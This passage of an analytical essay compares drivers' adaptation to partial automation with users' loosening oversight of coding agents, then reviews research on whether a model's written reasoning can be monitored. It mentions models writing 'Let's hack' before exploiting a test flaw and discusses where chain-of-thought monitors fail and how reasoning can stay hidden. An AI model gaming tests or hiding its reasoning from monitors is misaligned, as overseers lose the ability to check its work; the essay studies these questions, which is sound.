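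IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, that seems true only of group C. Weighting the percentages by hours driven gives distraction rates of about 11% with the system and 14% without it for group A, and about 11% and 12% for group B. The trend in these two groups is still worrying, and a month is too short to show where it ends.

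Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. These drivers drove more on highways and used the system much more than the earlier groups. Their training also emphasized the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Any of these differences, or the software, could explain the result. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system performs well may have led to the early distraction.

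Drivers also decided when to turn Pilot Assist on. If they chose quiet stretches of road, where they would have been more likely to eat or do something else distracting anyway, the comparison with manual driving overstates how much the system increases distraction.

### Learning the timing of the reminders

Most of these systems try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of Autopilot that checked for small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed an icon and a flashing blue light. After up to 15 seconds without a response, it added a tone, then more tones, and finally slowed the car down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

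The researchers followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders to hold the wheel rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles of Autopilot driving. Reminders that escalated to a later stage fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone before the warnings escalated.

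Drivers also learned when they could let go of the wheel again. When they got a reminder with their hands off the wheel, they took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on, both in the first week and in the last. But by the last week, they took their hands off about a second sooner once the reminder stopped. In the seconds around first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from the road and the car's display rose by 9 points.

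Drivers spent roughly 16 minutes per 1,000 miles under some kind of alert in the first week and 17 in the fourth, estimated by multiplying the number of reminders by their average length. So their lapses became shorter and more frequent, but the total time did not fall. That may still be an improvement, since the risk of a crash grows as a lapse gets longer.

Time under alert is a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Conversely, a driver could stop the alert with a knee while reading a message. Drivers learned from the reminders to nudge the wheel, which is what the sensor measured. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) gave 11 of 14 systems the lowest rating for their protections against misuse and inattention.

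Drivers seem to have learned more from the lockout. Nine of the 16 lockouts happened in the first week and only one in the fourth. However, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so this is mostly evidence about a single person. Nobody drove without reminders for comparison, and Mueller and colleagues examined behavior only around the alerts, so their results can't be used to calculate an offset ratio for the reminders.

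### Speeding with adaptive cruise control

Drivers can use automation to go faster as well as to look away. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) studied 40 drivers in the Boston area in free-flowing traffic. The likelihood of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% with lane centering added.

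IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) reports that, on roads with a 55 mph limit, speeders went a little over 1 mph faster with the systems on. By a standard formula, that raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10% if nothing else changes. But the formula doesn't include following distance, and adaptive cruise control (ACC) usually leaves a longer gap to the car ahead than people do. If the longer gap alone cut fatal crashes by 20% (an invented figure), the higher speed would reduce that cut to 12% (0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88), an offset ratio of 40%.

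This looks like the trade of safety for speed that economists expect, but there are more mundane explanations. In the cars that Monfort and colleagues studied, a button changed the set speed in steps of 5 mph, which made it easy to overshoot the limit. Drivers may also turn on ACC when they are already cruising above the limit.

### The crash record

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police reports from 17 American states to compare cars with and without partial automation. Nissan Rogues with partial automation were in 26% fewer rear-end crashes on highways than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the car is about to hit something.

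Cicchino then looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation. The Rogues that had it were in 43% fewer rear-end crashes on these roads. A system that is mostly off can't prevent many crashes, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference on highways too. The Rogue's advantage in crashes where a car drifted out of its lane was largest in the dark, which suggests that better headlights helped. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer such crashes than BMWs with only a lane-keeping aid, but the margin of error ran from 32% fewer to 17% more.

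She concluded that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit. That is a fair reading, but the result does not show that inattention canceled out a benefit. The records list each car's equipment but not whether it was on, and nobody ever used Super Cruise in 28% of the GM vehicles that had it. The potential benefit was also small, because only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021 were of the relevant types and happened on interstates, and emergency braking was already preventing some crashes of this kind. With an expected benefit so small and uncertain, an offset ratio is not very informative.

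Emergency braking has a much clearer record. It cut the Rogue's rear-end crashes on highways by 51%, close to the 49 to 50% found in studies of many makes. Because this figure comes from crashes on real roads, it already includes the effect of any carelessness the system may have encouraged. Antilock brakes did well on test tracks but disappointed on real roads, partly because drivers had to use them correctly. Emergency braking works even if the driver is looking at a phone, and most drivers trigger it too rarely to have much chance to adapt to it.

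Automatic emergency braking does not prevent every crash. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes tests in which three of four new models failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path. Even so, manufacturers have fulfilled a promise to put the technology on nearly all new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

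Newer results add little to the case for partial automation. CollisionWeek (2026) reported a study by GM and the University of Michigan in which driver-assistance features cut injury crashes by 14 to 57%, but that range covers assistance features in general, so it can't be attributed to supervised steering. The most striking recent figure is for cars that need no supervision. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, per mile, than human drivers in the same areas. They had to judge from written descriptions which of Waymo's crashes were that serious, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if they had misjudged many of them.

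### Felt safety, boredom and trust

A driver who picks up a phone while Pilot Assist is on may be compensating for feeling safer by accepting more distraction. She may instead be bored with watching the car steer itself and want something to keep her awake. Or she may have learned from weeks of smooth driving that she rarely needs to intervene.

The Volvo studies can partly separate boredom from learning because they followed the same people over time. The highway was presumably as dull in the first week as in the fourth, yet groups A and B became distracted only later, which looks more like learning, though a new car might hold off boredom for a few days. Group C was distracted immediately, which fits boredom better, but these drivers had also heard more about the system's benefits and may have trusted it from the start.

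Supervising a partially automated car also takes mental effort. Reagan and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers before and after six weeks of practice. After practice, partial automation took more mental effort than manual driving. That effort had fallen since the first test only on the simpler of the interstates, so the drivers seem to have relaxed where it was easiest to do so.

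Separating compensation from complacency is harder. A compensating driver chooses to pay less attention, while a complacent one stops paying attention without deciding to. The Autopilot drivers' timing looks deliberate, since someone whose mind had wandered would have no reason to let go of the wheel sooner after each alert. But they may have let go because they felt safe or because they found holding the wheel tiresome. Convenience clearly matters to some drivers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that people whose systems switch off when they steer were less willing to put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. Having to turn the system back on is a nuisance regardless of how dangerous they think the situation is.

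None of these studies can separate compensation from learned trust, because under either explanation drivers would pay less attention as they come to feel safer. The two also overlap, because trust is a belief about the system and compensation is one way of acting on that belief. Whether the belief is justified depends on how many hazards the system can handle alone.

Group C's figures for the last two weeks allow a rough estimate of how many hazards the system would have to handle to offset the added distraction. The estimate assumes that hazards arrive at random, that attentive drivers avoid all of them, and that distracted drivers avoid only those the system handles. Without the system, drivers would miss 18.7% of hazards. With it, they would be distracted for 33.7% of hazards, so the system would have to handle about 45% of hazards to keep drivers from missing more than they would without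 it (33.7% × 0.55 ≈ 18.7%).

If the system handled 80%, crashes would fall by 64% instead of the 80% expected from unchanged attention, so the offset ratio would be 20%. If it handled only 30%, crashes would rise by 26%, and the offset ratio would be about 187%. The drivers behave identically in both cases. They could not tell which system they had from a month of uneventful highway driving, because they would meet too few hazards.

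## Coding agents and the work people give them

Drivers paid less attention as they got used to partial automation, and programmers seem to do something similar with coding agents. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off for a whole session with a setting called full auto-approve. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

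Step-by-step approval can protect only sessions where it is turned on, so its maximum coverage falls from about 80% among new users to under 60% among very experienced ones. In the earlier invented example, moving to harder tasks reduced approval's coverage by five points. The drop here is about four times as large, and it doesn't depend on anyone changing their tasks.

The study compares people at different stages, though, and many beginners presumably never reach the later one. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, which makes them an unusual group.

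Suppose that 20 out of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit before session 750 and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 50 auto-approve, so the rate doubles to 40% although nobody changed their habits. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but users dropping out gradually could also produce it. Some users may also have wanted to auto-approve from the start but taken a while to find the setting, because manual approval is the default.

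### Approving each step or stepping in

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users oversee the agent differently, but not necessarily less effectively.

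Software suits this kind of oversight because people can test code and undo most changes. In a sample of nearly a million actions from Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a client. Stepping in afterwards is too late for those roughly 8,000 actions, so approval beforehand matters much more.

But the two rates are averages over everyone with similar experience, so they could come from different people. If auto-approved sessions make up 40% of turns and nobody interrupts them, users would need to interrupt only 15% of the remaining turns to produce an overall rate of 9%. The users who gave up approval would then provide no oversight while the agent worked. To rule this out, we would need the interruption rate within auto-approved sessions, which the study doesn't give.

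Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

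Interrupting an agent may also stop fewer actions than requiring approval. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports a 93% approval rate for permission requests, so an agent that asked 20 times in a session would get 1.4 refusals on average. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four turns in a typical session, so a 9% interruption rate means roughly one interruption every three sessions. How much protection users lose depends on how many of the refusals would have prevented an accident, since a user may also refuse a harmless command out of personal preference.

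The agent itself provides some oversight by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure what the user wants. It helps much less when the agent is confidently wrong or is doing something it shouldn't, because the safeguard then relies on the system it is supposed to check.

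Human involvement is also lower on complex work. The rates given earlier, 87% for the simplest actions and 67% for highly complex ones, may be too high because they come from Claude's reading of the records, and Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. So at least 13% of the simplest actions and 33% of highly complex ones had no human involved.

Failures, by contrast, were only slightly more common on harder work. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reported success rates of 70% for tasks that require less than a high school education and 66% for those that require a college degree. The two studies measure difficulty differently, but the drop in oversight looks much larger than the drop in reliability. The true drop in reliability is probably larger than four points, because users tend to bring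 Claude tasks they expect it to complete.

### How long people leave agents alone

Most turns are short enough to watch. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It declined somewhat after mid-January, when the mix of users and tasks was changing.

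The length grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation and that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious work. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because the study's seven-day averaging and users' gradual switch to new models would both smooth out a jump.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a jump in the length of the longest Claude Code runs when people started using a new model. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed usage records from other companies. The 99.9th percentile of run time was fairly steady with Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes when people first used Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90 minutes. Jellyfish suggests that users explore what a new model can do until they learn how long they can trust it to run.

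Most of these long turns had little human supervision. Jellyfish classed supervision as low if a person was active at most 30% of the time, which was true of 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest. Some of that difference is built into the measurement, because a turn ends when the user types something, so a turn can only be long if the user goes a long time without typing anything.

A long turn doesn't always mean ambitious work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another checked something every ten minutes without producing anything. An idle agent needs little supervision, so turn length is a poor measure of how much risk the user has accepted.

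### Harder work at Anthropic

The clearest sign that people give agents harder work comes from Anthropic's own staff. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Fixing a Python import problem was typical of the lower score, and building a caching system was typical of the higher one.

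People also stepped in less often. The average number of human turns in a transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the agent's longest unbroken run of actions grew from 9.8 to 21.2. Building new features rose from 14% to 37% of use, and design and planning rose from 1% to 10%.

So this group of users moved to harder work and supervised it less closely, at least as measured by how often they typed. But Anthropic released its Claude 4 models between the two samples, and a better model needs fewer corrections. The autonomy study found that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If users had simply stopped paying attention, we wouldn't expect their results to improve so much, although Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded.

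Employees estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. That is about 37 extra tasks for every 100 assisted tasks they would have done anyway (27 ÷ 73 = 0.37). The added work included documentation, data dashboards and small repairs that nobody had found time for. Much of it was not especially hard or risky, but each extra task is another chance for something to go wrong.

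These are self-reports from employees of the company that makes the product, and their answers were not anonymous. The transcripts are better evidence, but they show only shares of use, so they can't show whether the total amount of easy work fell.

The interviews suggest that employees were selective about the difficult work they handed over. They preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Many said they started with simple tasks and delegated more complex ones as their trust grew. One engineer compared this to first using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes and later following it without question on the daily commute.

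If people choose tasks that are easy to check, moving to harder tasks need not weaken their oversight much. But this requires hard tasks with easily checked results. Writing a program that must pass a set of tests is one example, but a flawed security design may look fine to anyone who isn't an expert. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that someone with less experience might have accepted.

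### Experienced users and newcomers

Outside Anthropic, people who have used Claude for longer also tend to bring it more demanding work. For the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and from the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be using Claude for work. The education needed to understand people's prompts rose by almost a year for each additional year since sign-up.

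Yet the average value of a Claude.ai task fell slightly, from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. Anthropic values a task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, as more people asked about things like sports results and the weather.

Both can be true because the mix of users changed. The table uses invented groups that reproduce the two actual averages.

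| | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations from established users | 70% | 49% |
| Average task value, established users | $52.00 | $53.00 |
| Average task value, newcomers | $43.00 | $43.00 |
| Average task value, everyone | $49.30 | $47.90 |

Established users move on to more valuable work and the value of newcomers' work stays the same, but the overall average falls because newcomers make up more of the total. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that people had switched to easier tasks. Similarly, an influx of cautious beginners could lower the overall auto-approval rate even while every existing user was auto-approving more.

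Along with new users, programmers contributed to the change by moving their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which took valuable tasks out of the chat data. Among business customers, the average value of tasks rose. A programmer who switched might have been doing harder work than before while appearing in the Claude.ai figures only for simple requests, such as recipes.

The comparison by tenure is also limited because it doesn't follow individual users over time. Experienced users may bring harder tasks because they have learned what Claude can do. Or the first people to sign up may have been programmers and researchers who brought hard tasks from the start, and those who found little use for Claude may have left. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

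It tried to separate these explanations by comparing success rates. Conversations with longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Comparing people within the same narrow type of task reduced the gap to about 3 points, and further adjusting for factors such as country and choice of model brought it to about 4. So differences in task choice don't fully explain the gap, which fits the idea that people improve with practice. But people who were good at using AI from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it, and these adjustments can't rule that out.

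On Claude.ai, longer-standing users were less likely to give Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth, and more likely to work through it in several rounds. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that people handed over the whole task in 27% of conversations in January 2025, 39% in August and 32% in November. The January and August figures alone would have suggested a strong trend toward looser supervision. The rise in auto-approval with experience may therefore be specific to coding agents, or to the very heavy users who reach 750 sessions.

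### Work that changes with the model and the calendar

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, an Anthropic study, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people over the seven months to April 2026. It estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the shares spent running software, analyzing data and writing documents rose.

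The value also rose within most kinds of work, by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so less bug-fixing doesn't fully explain the overall rise. The rise could still reflect different people doing the work, since the study did not track individuals. A task's price is only a loose guide to its difficulty, because a long, dull job can cost more than a short, hard one.

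A typical prompt from someone Claude rated an expert at the task led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. But experts also do different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the model and several other factors, each step up the five-level expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that amounts to about 41% more actions for experts than for novices, compared with 140% more before the adjustment. Most of the extra freedom experts seem to give the agent therefore comes from differences in the work and circumstances.

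People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This resembles how a manager works, and whether it is good oversight depends on where the dangers are. A user who decides to build a payment system and leaves the details to the agent has no control over details that could make theft possible.

More capable models seem to be an important reason people give coding agents harder work. Anthropic employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article about the company's October study of its own workforce. If more capable models are the main cause, most of the shift to harder work is workload drift.

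Workloads also change with the date. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) reports that work-related requests fall at weekends and tax questions surge around filing deadlines. A developer who introduced a safeguard on a Friday and compared the next two days with the previous two would see a large change in workload that the safeguard did not cause.

### Reading what agents write

A user who approves nothing while an agent works can still read its code before using it. However, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that people can no longer read most of what agents write. It reported that interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the week.

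For engineers and researchers, the figure is far higher. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) reports the study's estimate that reading one week's output would take 424 hours at 250 words a minute. Someone reading for 40 hours could get through about 9% of it. Much of that output probably doesn't need reading, just as people don't read every line a build system prints. But people read code more slowly than prose, so 250 words a minute is optimistic for the parts that need careful review.

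Jellyfish found that coding agents produced about 11,800 net lines of code on average in long turns with low supervision, compared with about 1,000 in long turns with high supervision. It could not tell whether supervision reduced the amount of code or whether people supervised the tasks that needed less code. Either way, a user who comes back after an hour has a very large amount of unread code.

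None of this measures how carefully people review the code they do read. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the workforce study, provides the closest evidence, a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. People deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is mildly reassuring, but engineers chose when to adopt agents. People also have to notice a fault before they reverse it, so if review had become less careful, faults could build up without an increase in reversals.

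Other companies' tools provide a little evidence. Suproteem Sarkar's 2025 study of sessions in the code editor Cursor, cited in Anthropic's autonomy study, found that experienced developers were more likely to accept agent-written code. They may trust the agent more, or they may write better instructions and get better code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can pass some approvals to a second AI agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. Osmani also describes a shift from users checking the work themselves to relying on evidence that the agent supplies, such as passing tests and screenshots.

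Neither account of what experienced users are doing fully explains this shift, because people have given up some direct oversight but put other checks in its place. At Anthropic, the share of employees' sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and this work includes having one agent review another's output. Whether this is safer depends on whether the reviewing agent catches what a person would have caught. If both agents run on the same model, they may well miss the same things.

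Human review could also get worse over time. Some engineers in the 2025 study worried that they were losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude, a problem that Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A few did some work without AI to stay in practice. If the worry is justified, even users who check as much as ever will catch fewer mistakes, and a count of approvals or interruptions won't show the decline.

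### Whether users are responding to a safeguard

None of these studies shows users responding to a safeguard. They describe how behavior differs with experience or changed over a few months, but they don't compare similar people with and without a given protection. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees as they adopted new AI tools, but measured output rather than caution.

A user who turns on auto-approve gives up the safeguard itself, which is closer to missing PrEP tablets than to using condoms less because of PrEP. It would count as risk compensation if the user did it because of some other protection, such as automated tests or a monitor run by the developer. The records don't show which protections users knew about or how much they relied on them.

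If users were compensating for approval itself, they would hand over harder work because approval made it feel safe. If complex tasks do come largely from experienced users, Anthropic's data are evidence against this. Those users are also the most likely to have turned approval off, and we would expect them to keep it on if it were what made them bold. Approval may still have made users bolder earlier, by letting cautious beginners see hundreds of harmless requests before they decided that they no longer needed to look.

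## Whether hard tasks make a model's reasoning readable

If users give agents harder tasks, readable reasoning should work as a safeguard on a larger share of them. But the figures in the invented example, 20% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones, were assumptions. Researchers have tested whether such a difference exists, mostly by measuring how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning.

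### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a Transformer works upward through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones. What a higher layer computes can reach a lower layer only through the token the model writes, which enters the bottom of the stack when the model chooses the next one.

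Suppose a model has four layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. If a calculation has ten steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the model needs at least three passes through its layers. It has to write the results of the fourth and eighth steps in its text so that the next pass can use them. A four-step calculation might leave no trace in the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit for real models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. To estimate it, they break the model down into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the last. Adding up four numbers counts as two operations, because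 the model can add two pairs at the same time and then combine the results. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens the model is working with. At the model's maximum length, that comes to 11,662. Doubling the amount of text adds only 20 operations to what the model can do silently, whereas every token it writes gives it a whole new pass. The figure is an upper limit set by the design of the model, so it doesn't show how much of that depth the model has learned to use.

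In this argument, a "hard" task is one that takes a long chain of dependent steps, such as writing a proof or a detailed plan. A question about an obscure fact can be hard too, but a model that has learned the fact may need very few steps to produce it. The argument therefore implies that models will write out long calculations and plans, but it implies much less about difficult questions in general.

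The argument also depends on a second claim, that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. They call the two claims together the externalized reasoning property.

DiffusionGemma shows how much depends on the second claim. It produces text through a series of drafts instead of token by token. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if the drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read them.

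### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The model may be unable to do the task without writing (necessity), or it may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to (propensity). Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, which helps anyone monitoring them. But Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

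The distinction matters because a propensity to write out reasoning is easier to lose. For example, if developers reward a model for short reasoning, it may stop mentioning things it doesn't need to write down. The need to write out reasoning should be more durable, although it applies to fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing.

The 2025 paper makes fairly modest claims about what is guaranteed when a model needs to write out its reasoning. Even on a hard task, the model may write reasoning that looks harmless and leave out the incriminating part. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. When the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

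Jakub Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, who both co-wrote the paper, have since described a decline in monitorability. Pachocki, of OpenAI, is quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* as calling chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and "trending in a negative direction". Gizmodo reports that Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the lower monitorability of its GPT-6 Astra model to greater intelligence rather than a change in architecture. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) consider the cause unclear and think greater depth could be a significant part of it.

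### When the model settles on an answer

If a model needs its written reasoning, it shouldn't have the answer before it starts to write. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. A second AI system, the monitor, read the text up to the same point and tried to identify the answer the model had reached.

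On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes accurately predicted the model's answer almost from the start, long before the monitor did. On a question about the meaning of the phrase "New World Order", the probe predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text performative.

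On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor both began near chance and improved at about the same pace. Boppana and colleagues summarize the contrast with scores of 0.417 for the easier questions and 0.012 for the hard ones.

These scores measure the difference in how fast the two accuracies rise, not the size of the gap between the model's internal answer and its text. Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs from 40% to 90% over the course of the reasoning, while the monitor's climbs from 20% to 70%. Both gain 50 points, so the score is zero, even though the monitor is 20 points behind throughout. On hard questions, the probe was still somewhat ahead of the monitor, but the score of 0.012 means that more writing helped both about equally.

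The contrast was also weaker in GPT-OSS, the other large model they tested, which scored 0.435 on the easier questions and 0.227 on the hard ones. Even on hard questions, much of what DeepSeek-R1 wrote may have been unnecessary. By stopping the model as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80%, Boppana and colleagues cut half of the text on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of the accuracy.

Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 answered the same MMLU questions, which were harder for them. The gap between probe and monitor was narrower for these models, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. This is what we would expect if difficulty relative to the model's ability matters.

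*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that seems to point the other way. At each step of a model's reasoning, the paper compares whether the model's internal activity favored the correct answer with whether its text had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two matched on 61.9% of steps. They tended to match less often in settings where written reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). If written reasoning improves accuracy because the model needs it, we might expect them to match more often in those settings.

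Most of that correlation comes from ProsQA, a set of planning problems, and there was no significant relationship when the test used only rank order. One model solved 98.3% of the ProsQA problems, although its internal answer matched its text on only a third of steps. Perhaps it needed a few written steps to find the answer and then kept writing after it no longer needed to.

On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, the match was 70 to 81% in all nine models, which fits the findings of Boppana and colleagues better. Some of these matches may be uninformative, because a model that never finds the correct answer counts as matching at every step.

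For safety, it may not matter much when the answer appears in the reasoning. A monitor that can read all the reasoning before an agent acts works almost as well if the conclusion comes late. It matters more whether the reasoning text influences what the model does.

### Planting errors in the reasoning

Jia and Mu tested whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step to something false, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Sometimes the model ignored the error, and sometimes it corrected it. If it followed the error to a wrong answer, the answer must have depended at least partly on the text.

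The table shows how often planted errors led to wrong answers, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets. Only the third model has specialized reasoning training, as it was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Problems | Gemma | Llama | DeepSeek distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
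| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In Gemma, the errors carried through about ten times as often on the hardest set as on the easiest. But the type of error also differed between sets. Jia and Mu changed numbers and signs in the arithmetic problems, and inserted false statements in the other two sets, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Some kinds of error may simply influence models more than others.

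A matched comparison tested two kinds of error, changed numbers and false statements, on both easy and hard arithmetic. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and 64.5% on harder, multistep arithmetic. False statements did so in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. Both kinds of error caused more wrong answers on the harder problems, so the kind of error can't explain the whole pattern.

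Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error. The 0.8% figure understates the effect on hard arithmetic, where the kind of error changed the rate by 46 percentage points. On hard logic and counting problems, changed numbers carried through in only 16 to 19% of cases, presumably because the numbers had little to do with the task.

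Jia and Mu most trust the comparison within MMLU, where every subject has the same format and got the same kinds of error. The rate there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

That range supports a link with difficulty, but it doesn't fit the argument about long chains of steps very well, because global facts is largely a test of recall. Gemma may have followed the planted errors there because it was uncertain of the answer and the text was worded confidently. If so, the experiment measures the model's uncertainty as well as its need to write out its reasoning.

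The size of the effect is uncertain too. Two people who checked a sample of Gemma's answers blamed the planted error in none of the arithmetic cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases. The tasks rank in the same order as before, but the rise is much smaller than with the automated labels.

Planted errors had far less effect on the DeepSeek distilled model. It followed them more often as its accuracy fell, as expected, but the gradient was much weaker. At accuracies of 52.4%, 38.5% and 20.2%, it followed 2.7%, 5.1% and 16.8% of planted errors, whereas Llama followed more than 60% at around 40% accuracy. Jia and Mu say that the DeepSeek model's results don't track its accuracy, because errors carried through less often on MMLU than on school arithmetic, but by their own figures MMLU was the easier of the two for this model.

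This doesn't necessarily make the DeepSeek distilled model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. The model seems to have corrected many of the errors in writing, where a monitor could see the corrections, although their number depends heavily on how the researchers define a correction. But this does mean results from Gemma and Llama may be a poor guide to today's leading models, nearly all of which have had reasoning training. All three models were also small, and the DeepSeek model's results rest on only 1,603 attempts.

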